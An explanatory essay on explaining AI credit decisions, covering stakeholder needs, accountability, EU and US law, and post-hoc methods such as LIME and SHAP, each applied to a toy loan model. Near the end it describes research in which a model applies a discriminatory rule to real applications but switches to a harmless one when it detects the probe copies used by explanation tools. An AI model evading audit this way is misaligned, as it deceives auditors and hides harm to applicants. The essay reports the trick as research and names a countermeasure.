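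| Managing-user | The bank's management | Whether the model does what the bank ordered, and what its limits are |
| Decision-recipient | The applicant | Why the bank refused her, and whether the grounds were fair |
| Regulator | The financial supervisor | Whether the bank's models meet the standards, and whether the bank can explain them |

Cheon thinks developers do not strictly need an explicable model for their own work, because they could make a model reliable without making it explicable. The pneumonia model from the previous section suggests that they need explicability more than Cheon allows, since inspecting that model would have been the easiest way for them to discover its danger. Regulators do not need an explanation of every decision. In Cheon's account, they demand explicable systems mostly on behalf of the people the decisions affect.

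Managers are often in a weak position because they buy models they cannot inspect. In a 2024 survey by two British financial regulators, half the respondents said they only partially understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, cites this survey in its review of how regulators handle the problem. It notes that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while local ones matter more to individual customers. Most existing requirements covered in the review do not make this distinction.

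The roles can overlap. Someone who picks a film from a list of recommendations is both the user and the recipient. In medicine the doctor uses the system, but the patient makes the final choice of treatment and so needs some of what a user needs.

### Does the bank owe the applicant an explanation?

Robbins holds that an explanation should go to the person who uses the algorithm, because he takes the purpose of explanation to be human control, and the applicant does not control the decision. A system that detects brain tumours might produce a heat map of the parts of the scan that contributed most to its diagnosis. The map would mean nothing to most patients, but the physician who answers for the diagnosis could assess it. Similarly, an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her can't tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal.

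There is a good case for explaining outputs to users. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes the best recommendation it can from its own data, while the person in charge has another piece of information. Together, the data and this information would show that the recommendation is terrible, but the person can't combine them without knowing what the system relied on. For example, a loan officer might know that an applicant paid off her debts yesterday. If the model refused her because of debt, the officer should probably overrule it, but if it refused her because of irregular income, the repayment may make no difference.

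Cheon accepts that users need explanations and argues that recipients do too. Explanations support the user's autonomy and give the recipient *warranted* trust, meaning trust that the system and the people behind it deserve. A reassuring letter might increase trust without making it more deserved. Cheon agrees that an applicant may need background knowledge to judge a reason, but denies that this makes the reason unnecessary.

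Cheon's conclusion seems right, though warranted trust may not be the best argument for it. An independent auditor could check the lender's model and publish the result, and applicants might then be justified in trusting the model without receiving an explanation, as Cheon allows for pills. But an auditor of the model does not check the facts about each applicant. Although an applicant knows less than a loan officer about whether a certain level of debt justifies a refusal, she knows better than anyone whether the debt is hers. If a credit agency has confused her with someone of the same name, she may be the only one who can notice, and only if the lender tells her that debt was the reason. Robbins partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says applicants should sometimes receive explanations for other ethical goals, including contesting incorrect decisions.

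According to WiredGov's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, members of the public on citizens' juries for the ICO wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice so that they could challenge the decisions, learn from them and check that the treatment was fair. In healthcare they preferred to know that a decision was accurate. They expected an explanation from AI only where they would expect one from a human. This is close to Robbins's view that the need for an explanation comes from the decision.

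### Reasons and causes

Suppose the bank now writes to the applicant, "Your application resembled applications that we refused in the past." This may well be true, but it would be just as true of every other refusal. It does not specify how her application resembled the others, so neither she nor the loan officer can compare the grounds for refusal with any standard of good lending.

Robbins describes the problem as a confusion between how something happened and why. His daughter could explain hitting her brother by describing how she moved her arm, but he wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal. AlphaGo's developers published an account of how it chooses a move by simulating many continuations and playing the move it visited most often. Because this account applies to every move, it gives no information specific to any one of them. Robbins wants a list of all and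 only the considerations that contributed to the decision.

He calls the unsatisfactory kind of explanation "causal", which is slightly misleading, because the claim that low debt would have changed the answer is also about causes. Cheon suggests that recipients may need this second kind of causal explanation. Its terms, such as "debt" and "home", refer to facts about the applicant that a person can weigh, while "resemblance to past refusals" only describes how the system works.

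It is less clear whether a model can have reasons at all. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between three kinds of reason. Normative reasons count in favour of an act, motivating reasons are those for which someone acts, and explanatory reasons account for why the act happened. If John punches Peter for betraying him, the betrayal is John's motivating reason, while John's knowledge of it is an explanatory one. A model presumably has no mental states, so it is doubtful that anything motivates it. The bank doesn't have to settle that question. Studying the model can help it report which facts made the difference, as it is required to do, but the bank must itself argue that those facts are good grounds for refusing a loan.

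A good outcome does not justify a decision made for a bad reason. Robbins imagines a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced. It might be the best move available, but nobody should take the player's advice next time. An algorithm could likewise label someone dangerous because of his race and happen to be right.

Reasons also commit whoever gives them. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason for a decision is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. A bank that cites high debt and the lack of a home implies that it refuses other people with steady incomes in the same position, whereas the remark about past refusals commits it to almost nothing. If the bank cites debt and the lack of a home, the applicant has a real objection if her neighbour is in the same position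 and got a loan.

### An audience, a language and a purpose

Even a proper reason may be useless to some audiences. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) accounts for this by defining an explanation of a model as a representation of it in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. The language might be algebra, a diagram or plain English. A model is explainable if some explanation represents it accurately, uses a language the audience understands and achieves the purpose.

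An engineer who wants to check the arithmetic in the lender's model needs the three weights and the pass mark. A loan officer who wants to know when to expect a refusal is better off with the decision tree, and the applicant needs a sentence or two about her own case. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Investigators need a detailed record of how the car's systems processed the scene, but the driver only needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

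Older work tended to look for transparency in the model itself. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave what is probably the best-known statement of this approach. He complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated three senses in which a model might be transparent:

- A *simulatable* model is one whose every calculation a person could work through in a reasonable time.
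- In a *decomposable* model, each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- An *algorithmically transparent* model comes from a training procedure that people understand, for example one that provably arrives at a unique solution.

The three-weight model is easily simulatable, since a person has to add up at most three numbers. It also looks decomposable, but the intuitive reading of its weights is wrong, because debt seems to matter more than home ownership. Lipton warned about this with the example of vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age. The three-weight model also fails the unique-solution test for algorithmic transparency, since the order of the training examples affects the final weights.

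Lipton denied that decision trees or linear models are inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that the path to one output can be short even in an enormous tree, so a person might follow a single decision without being able to grasp the whole model. His three terms are still in use, though not always with his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, whereas Lipton's meaning concerned training.

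Lipton's list already implies an audience, because how much time is "reasonable" depends on the person. But if explanations are judged relative to an audience, a soothing falsehood might count as a good one. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, consider it fundamentally unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limitations they cannot understand. Merry and colleagues guard against this by requiring accuracy whoever the audience is. Their standard of proof still depends on the audience. They count a claim about a model as verifiable if there is a way to check it that the intended audience accepts as adequate, and a trusting applicant might accept the bank's word.

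### Four requirements

Together these arguments suggest four requirements for an explanation:

- **Faithful:** it matches what the model does.
- **Understandable:** the people it is for can follow it and draw correct conclusions from it.
- **Sufficient:** it contains enough for them to contest the decision or change the outcome.
- **Checkable:** a third party can find out whether it is true.

The first three roughly follow the definition by Merry and colleagues, but with a more specific purpose. The fourth addresses a question Lipton left open: how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

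An account of a model is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its inner steps match too. The short decision tree is behaviourally faithful to the three-weight model, since their answers always agree, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because the model adds up weights instead of checking a series of conditions. Behavioural faithfulness is enough for the applicant, since what she can do next depends only on the outputs. An engineer who plans to adjust a weight needs to know the inner steps.

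To be understandable, an explanation has to let its audience work things out. *Explanatory pragmatism* tests explainability by whether the audience can draw the inferences it needs for its purposes. The refused applicant should be able to work out that paying off her debts would get her the loan, and that she would be refused again if she then lost her job. A letter that mentions only debt and home ownership fails this test, because she couldn't learn from it that a steady income is essential.

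With larger models, more faithful explanations tend to be harder to understand. Gilpin and colleagues point out that listing all of a neural network's parameters and operations always gives a complete explanation of it. For one widely used image classifier, that list would contain about 50 million parameters and, for a single picture, about 10 billion operations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Gilpin and colleagues recommend offering descriptions at several levels of detail, so that a reader who distrusts a simple version can ask for a fuller one.

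Sufficiency covers two needs that call for different information. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which figures the bank used, such as the debt on her file, and where it got them. To change the outcome, she needs to know how much debt counts as low. She also needs advice she can act on, which probably rules out buying a home. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest telling a customer, for example, that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) calls for interactive methods that support dialogue and make decisions easier to contest. The applicant could then ask what would happen if she paid off half the debt.

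Lenders can object that people who know how to change the outcome will game the system. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as much as before, which makes them no more likely to repay. This is a real drawback of explaining credit decisions, but he also reports that the credit-scoring companies FICO and Experian acknowledge the manipulation and even suggest guides to improving one's rating, so they apparently find it tolerable. A lender whose model is so easy to manipulate also has a reason to look for a better measure of debt.

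The applicant cannot check the bank's explanation herself, but an auditor with access to the model could rerun her application, first with low debt and then with a home. Merry and colleagues recommend keeping a claim separate from the evidence for it, so that one explanation can serve both people. They compare this to medicine, where a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, while a pharmacologist can examine the trials.

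An explanation that meets all four requirements may still reveal an indefensible reason. Merry and colleagues write that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong", and finding such faults is one of the main uses of an explanation.

### What accountability requires

If the bank displayed its short decision tree in every branch, applicants would understand the model fully but would not know who had chosen it, who could overrule it or where to complain.

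In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi define accountability as a relation in which an agent must justify its conduct to a "forum" that can question and judge it. For the loan, the agent is the bank and the forum could be an ombudsman. Accountability also requires standards for judging the bank, a procedure for calling it to account, and consequences if it has done wrong. The scrutiny has to come from outside the bank, because an agent that answers only to itself is not accountable.

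So the bank has to name someone who will answer for the decision. Baum and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with a company whose fully automated hiring system ranks a Black woman called April last, perhaps because of her race or gender. No person excluded her, so there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a "responsibility gap". Baum and colleagues argue that even those who built or bought the system may not be responsible if nobody could have foreseen the discrimination. And if only the developer is responsible, the many companies that use the system have little incentive to be careful. Baum and colleagues would often have a human make the final decision, with access to an explanation of the system's recommendation. That person needs enough time to read the explanation, or they are only there to take the blame for the company.

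Explanations can even make it harder to see who is responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people may blame a system that appears to give reasons for its decisions, and overlook the humans behind it. The wording of a bank's refusal letter might therefore matter, since "We refused your application because of your debt" makes the bank's role clearer than "The system found your debt too high."

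Records matter just as much. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as only one contribution to accountability, alongside the ability to trace and audit what a system did, which generally requires logs. The table quantifies the three possible mistakes mentioned earlier. Each would lead the lender to refuse an applicant with a steady income, low debt and no home, whom it ought to approve.

| What went wrong | Facts the model received | Weights of I, D and H | Pass mark | Her total | Who made the mistake |
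|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit agency reported high debt | I=1, D=0, H=0 | 1.25, 1, 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 | The agency |
| The vendor stopped training after one correction | I=1, D=1, H=0 | 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 2 | 1.75 | The vendor |
| A manager raised the pass mark | I=1, D=1, H=0 | 1.25, 1, 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 | The bank |

A good explanation of the decision would expose the agency's mistake, because the applicant would see a debt she doesn't have. But it wouldn't distinguish the vendor's mistake from the bank's, because both produce the same rule, which approves only people with a steady income, low debt and a home. An auditor could read the current weights and pass mark, but would still need to know which values the vendor delivered, who changed them and when. The bank therefore has to keep records of the training data, each version of the model, the choices people made about it and the facts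 the model received in each case. Novelli and colleagues compare the difficulty of assigning blame for AI to the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can tell who is responsible. That problem is much worse without records, though records can't remove it.

The applicant also needs a way to appeal. The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, which has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025, includes a "responsibility explanation". According to RPC's *ICO publishes guidance on AI decision making*, this covers who was involved in a decision, who is accountable and whom to contact for a human review. The ICO also expects organisations to record all the decisions an AI system makes and whether anyone contested them. A web page that gives people a fully automated decision should also give them a simple way to reach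 a member of staff who can intervene. The ICO adds that people are more likely to contest decisions they don't understand, so poor explanations may also create extra work for the bank.

Whoever hears the appeal needs the power to reverse the refusal and to have the model corrected. If the vendor or the pass mark was at fault, the model is also rejecting indebted homeowners with steady incomes, whom the lender's rule would approve, and granting this applicant her loan would not help them.

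## What explanations does the law require?

A refused credit applicant's right to an explanation depends on where she lives and on whether a person took part in the decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions, and the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use.

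### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

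Articles 13 to 15 set out what the organisation has to tell her. Article 13 applies when it collects data from her, and Article 14 when it gets the data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Article 15 lets her request information, including after a decision. For the automated decisions in Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences for her.

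None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. Only recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists one among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties on their own, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

Sceptics pointed out that Article 22 includes the recital's other safeguards but omits the right to an explanation, presumably on purpose. They also argued that because organisations give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before making a decision, "the logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general there, and should mean the same in Article 15. On this reading, the applicant would get a global explanation but not a local one. Their opponents replied that she can use Article 15 after the refusal, when there is a decision to explain, and that she can hardly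 contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely sided with the opponents in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025, which concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The company had told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain, the company invoked trade secrecy.

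An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The company told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and she went back to court. By then there was also reason to think the company's information was false, since the score it had shown her indicated very good credit.

The toy lender shows how little "equal weighting" reveals. Suppose its model gives each of the three facts a weight of 1. An applicant then needs any one fact to get a loan if the pass mark is 1, any two if it is 2, and all three if it is 3. Our applicant, who has only a steady income, would get a loan if the pass mark were 1 but not if it were 2 or 3. In each case, the lender could truthfully tell her that it weighs the facts equally.

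An expert for the Vienna court thought CK should receive far more. Suppose our applicant owes 14,000 and the lender treats anything below 10,000 as low debt. The expert's list would then give her:

- the data the lender used: a steady income, debts of 14,000 and no home
- the formula: 1.25 × I + 1 × D + 0.75 × H, with approval at 2 or more
- her value for each factor: 1.25, 0 and 0
- the ranges that receive the same value: all debts of 10,000 or more count as D=0

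To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result, because they need one to make proper use of their right to contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. This description must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company must provide it even if the system is complex.

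This seems right even for the toy model, whose formula is easy to work out but has misleading weights.

The CJEU also suggested that, for credit profiles, a national court could accept a simpler explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Our applicant would be told that either low debt or a home would have got her the loan. This explanation only has to be behaviourally faithful, whereas "the procedure and principles actually applied" sounds more like a demand for the model's inner steps. The judgment leaves national courts to decide whether the simpler explanation can satisfy that wording.

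Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. So the authority or court can check the company's explanation, but the judgment does not require companies to give applicants enough information to check it themselves.

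The duty to explain applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. A bank might try to avoid it by buying a score from another company and having a clerk sign the refusal. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling (summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox), the same court held that the score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company then owes the explanation. But if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the GDPR's right to an explanation probably does not apply.

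### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, who develops it, from its *deployer*, who uses it. For the loan, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its outputs. Article 13 would help bank managers who buy models they cannot inspect, but it gives the applicant no rights.

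Her right comes from Article 86, which covers nearly all the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among them. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it also covers decisions by a loan officer who follows a model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR covers most fully automated refusals.

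The EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, gives these dates:

| Provision | Where it is in the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for Annex III uses such as credit assessment | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
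| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | The later section on remedies | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 took effect in August 2026 as planned, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But the right it grants probably has almost no effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list is enough. However, Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, including every credit model in use today, until somebody significantly changes their design. A court might hesitate to accept that Article 86 took effect but did nothing, but the wording of Article 111 is hard to read any other way.

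The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. A bank would owe no explanation under Article 86 as long as it kept its old model without significant changes, but it would owe one if it switched to a more interpretable model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation after the Omnibus became law.

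### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant did not meet the required score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The lender must write to her within 30 days and either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

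In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that this duty also applies to complex algorithms (CFPB 2022). According to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the guidance barred lenders from using a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. This is close to Robbins's rule that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require an explanation. A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), barred lenders who use AI from relying on a reason listed in the bureau's sample forms if it did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

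Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. The bureau complained that many of the documents went beyond the law, but did not specifically criticize these two. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

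Liput's (2026) trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. The column may have the wrong year, because the circular's number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not list the notices among the main changes. It does list the end of the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. So an applicant may still learn that a lender refused her because of a factor that mostly disadvantages one ethnic group, but she has fewer grounds to challenge the refusal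 under Regulation B.

An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that reviews an applicant's rental history. If a credit reporting agency supplied the record, the lender must name the agency and tell the applicant that she can dispute the record. If the lender got the record another way, she may not get the same notice. States are also adding their own rules. Colorado's new AI rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

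### Three letters to the same applicant

Under the GDPR, after a fully automated refusal, a bank that took the ruling seriously could answer the applicant's request like this:

> Our system refused your application automatically. It used three facts: you have a steady income, you owe 14,000 and you do not own a home. The credit agency named below gave us the figure for your debts. The system approves people who have a steady income and either owe less than 10,000 or own a home. It would have approved you if you had met either of the last two conditions. You can contest this decision, give us your point of view and ask a member of staff to review it.

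If a loan officer made the decision and Article 86 applied, the bank could write:

> A loan officer refused your application after our AI system recommended refusing it. The system assesses income, debt and home ownership, and the officer makes the final decision. The main elements of the decision were that you have debts of 14,000 and do not own a home.

An American lender could send this:

> We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are your level of debt and your home ownership status. The credit reporting agency named below gave us the figure for your debts. It did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your report from the agency within 60 days and dispute any errors in it.

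The applicant gets the American letter without having to know about a right and invoke it, which is a clear advantage. But the letter lists two reasons without saying that fixing either would be enough, so she might give up, thinking she has to both pay off her debts and buy a home. It also doesn't tell her how much debt is too much. Regulation B's official commentary allows this, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Article 86 letter has the same two gaps, and the article's wording does not clearly forbid them.

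The first letter is the most useful of the three, but a bank could probably send a shorter one that doesn't mention the need for a steady income and gives only the changes that would have reversed the result. The CJEU suggests that such a letter may be enough.

### Words without a test

The laws meet the four requirements from the previous section to different degrees:

| Requirement | GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
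|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The explanation must describe what the company actually applied | Not stated | The reasons must be accurate |
| Understandable | Concise, intelligible and in plain language | "Clear" | Specific, though a single phrase may do |
| Sufficient | Enough to contest the decision | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The principal reasons, without what would reverse the refusal |
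| Checkable | An authority or court can obtain the details | She can complain to an authority | Regulators can examine the lender |

These laws do better on accountability, because in each case the applicant can identify an organisation that owes her an answer, and a public body can take action against that organisation. Her protection in the United States is weaker than it appears in the table now that the federal consumer bureau has reduced its enforcement, although state authorities and other federal regulators can still act.

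None of these laws gives a technical test for its key terms. They don't specify how closely an explanation must match a model to describe what the company "actually applied", or how many applicants must understand an explanation correctly for it to be "clear".

Regulation B's commentary comes closest, because it describes acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. One is to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In the toy model, these are the person with a steady income and low debt, who scores 2.25, and the indebted homeowner, who scores 2. If there is one of each, they average 0.5 points for debt and 0.375 for home ownership. Our applicant has no points for either, so her larger shortfall is in debt, and the lender lists debt first. If the two weights were swapped, the model would make the same decisions,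 but the lender would list home ownership first. So a lender can follow an approved method and give a ranking of reasons that depends only on the order of its training examples.

European technical standards might eventually make Article 13 more precise. Under the Act, a system that meets harmonised standards counts as complying with the requirements they cover. For high-risk systems, those requirements are in Section 2 of Chapter III, which includes Article 13 but not Article 86. The European Commission also published draft guidelines in 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they cover which systems count as high-risk and the separate transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. These subjects don't determine what a refused loan applicant should be told about the decision.

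For now, courts and regulators have to interpret these words case by case. To decide whether Dun & Bradstreet has told CK the truth, the court in Vienna needs a way to compare the company's explanation with what its system did. An expert can recalculate the score if the system uses a simple formula. If it uses a large opaque model, the expert could repeat the calculation and still not know which principles it followed, and the company might not know either.

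## Can explanations added after training meet the demand?

A company that cannot follow its own model can still study it from outside, by changing the inputs and watching the output. Many post-hoc methods work this way. The best known are local surrogate models, Shapley values, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. The toy lender is small enough that we can compare each method's explanation with the rule the model actually uses.

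### A simple formula fitted around one case

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a single decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that case. Researchers call the formula a *local surrogate*. For the refused applicant, who has a steady income, high debt and no home, a stripped-down version works like this:

1. Make copies of the application with one or more facts changed.
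2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as more facts change.
4. Find the formula a + b × I + c × D + d × H that best matches the outputs, counting errors on heavier copies more.
5. Report b, c and d as the importance of income, debt and home ownership.

Only eight applications are possible, so the lender can use them all. If each changed fact halves a copy's weight, each fact keeps its original value in copies that make up two thirds of the total weight. Income makes a difference only in copies with low debt or a home, and b is the weighted share of those copies, 1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9. Debt makes a difference only in copies with a steady income and no home, so c is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Since d is also 4/9, the surrogate ranks income first.

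If each changed fact instead cuts the weight to a quarter, the same calculation gives 9/25 for income and 16/25 each for debt and home ownership. Income drops to last place, although the model, the applicant and the refusal have not changed. If the weights shrink even faster, the three numbers approach 0, 1 and 1, which is what the lender would find by changing one fact at a time. With a real model, someone has to choose the size of the neighbourhood without knowing the rule, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

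### Sharing out the difference from the average

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who had cooperated. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the facts on the application take the place of the players, and the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output takes the place of the winnings.

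To compute an average, the lender has to assume how the three facts are distributed among its applicants. If each fact is independently true with probability 1/2, the model approves 3/8 of applicants on average. Our applicant's output is 0, so the three facts have to account for a difference of −3/8.

The method reveals her facts one at a time and records how the expected approval rate changes. Learning that she has a steady income raises it from 3/8 to 3/4, because she now needs only low debt or a home. Learning that her debt is high lowers it to 1/2, and learning that she has no home lowers it to 0. The changes depend on the order in which the facts are revealed, so the method averages them over all six orders.

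| Order of revealing | Income | Debt | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, home | +3/8 | −2/8 | −4/8 |
| Income, home, debt | +3/8 | −4/8 | −2/8 |
| Debt, income, home | +2/8 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
| Home, income, debt | +2/8 | −4/8 | −1/8 |
| Debt, home, income | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| Home, debt, income | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

The values add up to −9/24, or −3/8, as they should. They also correctly show that debt and home ownership are interchangeable, which is hard to see from the model's three weights.

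The positive value for income could mislead her. While D and H are both 0, the model refuses her whether or not she has a steady income, so her income did not help her. It gets +5/24 because the method averages over other applicants, and a steady income helps those with low debt or a home. If a letter told her that income had counted in her favour, she might reasonably conclude that she had come closer to a loan than someone without a steady income, and in a sense she had. But she would be wrong to conclude that her income made a difference to this decision.

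The average also depends on the comparison group. If the lender compares her with a single approved applicant who has all three advantages, the values become 0 for income and −1/2 each for debt and home. Both sets of numbers are correct Shapley values for the same refusal.

### Maps and smallest changes

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The simplest kind uses the *gradient*, which measures how fast the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. A related method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often all black, to the actual image.

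The gradient of the toy lender's total is its three misleading weights (1.25, 1 and 0.75), so it is the same for every applicant. The gradient of the final yes-or-no decision is even less useful, because it is zero nearly everywhere. A tiny change in the total almost never moves it across the pass mark.

Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output, without measuring how important each input was. For our applicant, that change is either having low debt or owning a home. Anyone who can run the model can check such a claim in seconds, which is a big advantage over the other methods. The weakness is that a real application might have hundreds of small changes that would reverse the result, and somebody has to pick the two or three that go in the letter.

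Here are the results for the refused applicant side by side.

| Method | Income | Debt | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate, each change halves the weight | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Local surrogate, each change quarters the weight | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Shapley value, compared with the average applicant | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Shapley value, compared with an applicant who has everything | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
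| Gradient of the total | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual: would changing this fact alone bring approval? | No | Yes | Yes |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. The numbers differ because the methods measure different things, and a loan officer who saw only one row could not know that.

### Broken models, deceptive models and a choice of answers

Researchers found serious problems with these methods between 2018 and 2022. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the model has learned. A saliency map that reflects this learning should change completely. Plain gradients did change, but some popular methods still produced nearly the same map, with the outline of the bird or dog clearly marked. Those methods were mostly detecting edges in the picture.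 Their maps had looked convincing because people expect a model to use the animal's outline.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a company could deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on altered copies of real cases, many of which look unlike anything a real person would submit. The researchers built models that applied a discriminatory rule to real cases but switched to a harmless one when they detected an altered copy. The explanations then mostly described the harmless rule. An auditor could get round this particular trick by testing the model only on realistic applications, such as those in the bank's files, but would first have to suspect the deception.

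A related problem for honest companies is that explanation methods can contradict each other. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared popular methods on the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and even about whether an input had counted for or against the result. The data scientists the researchers interviewed had run into such disagreements at work and had no principled way to settle them, so many used the method they liked best.

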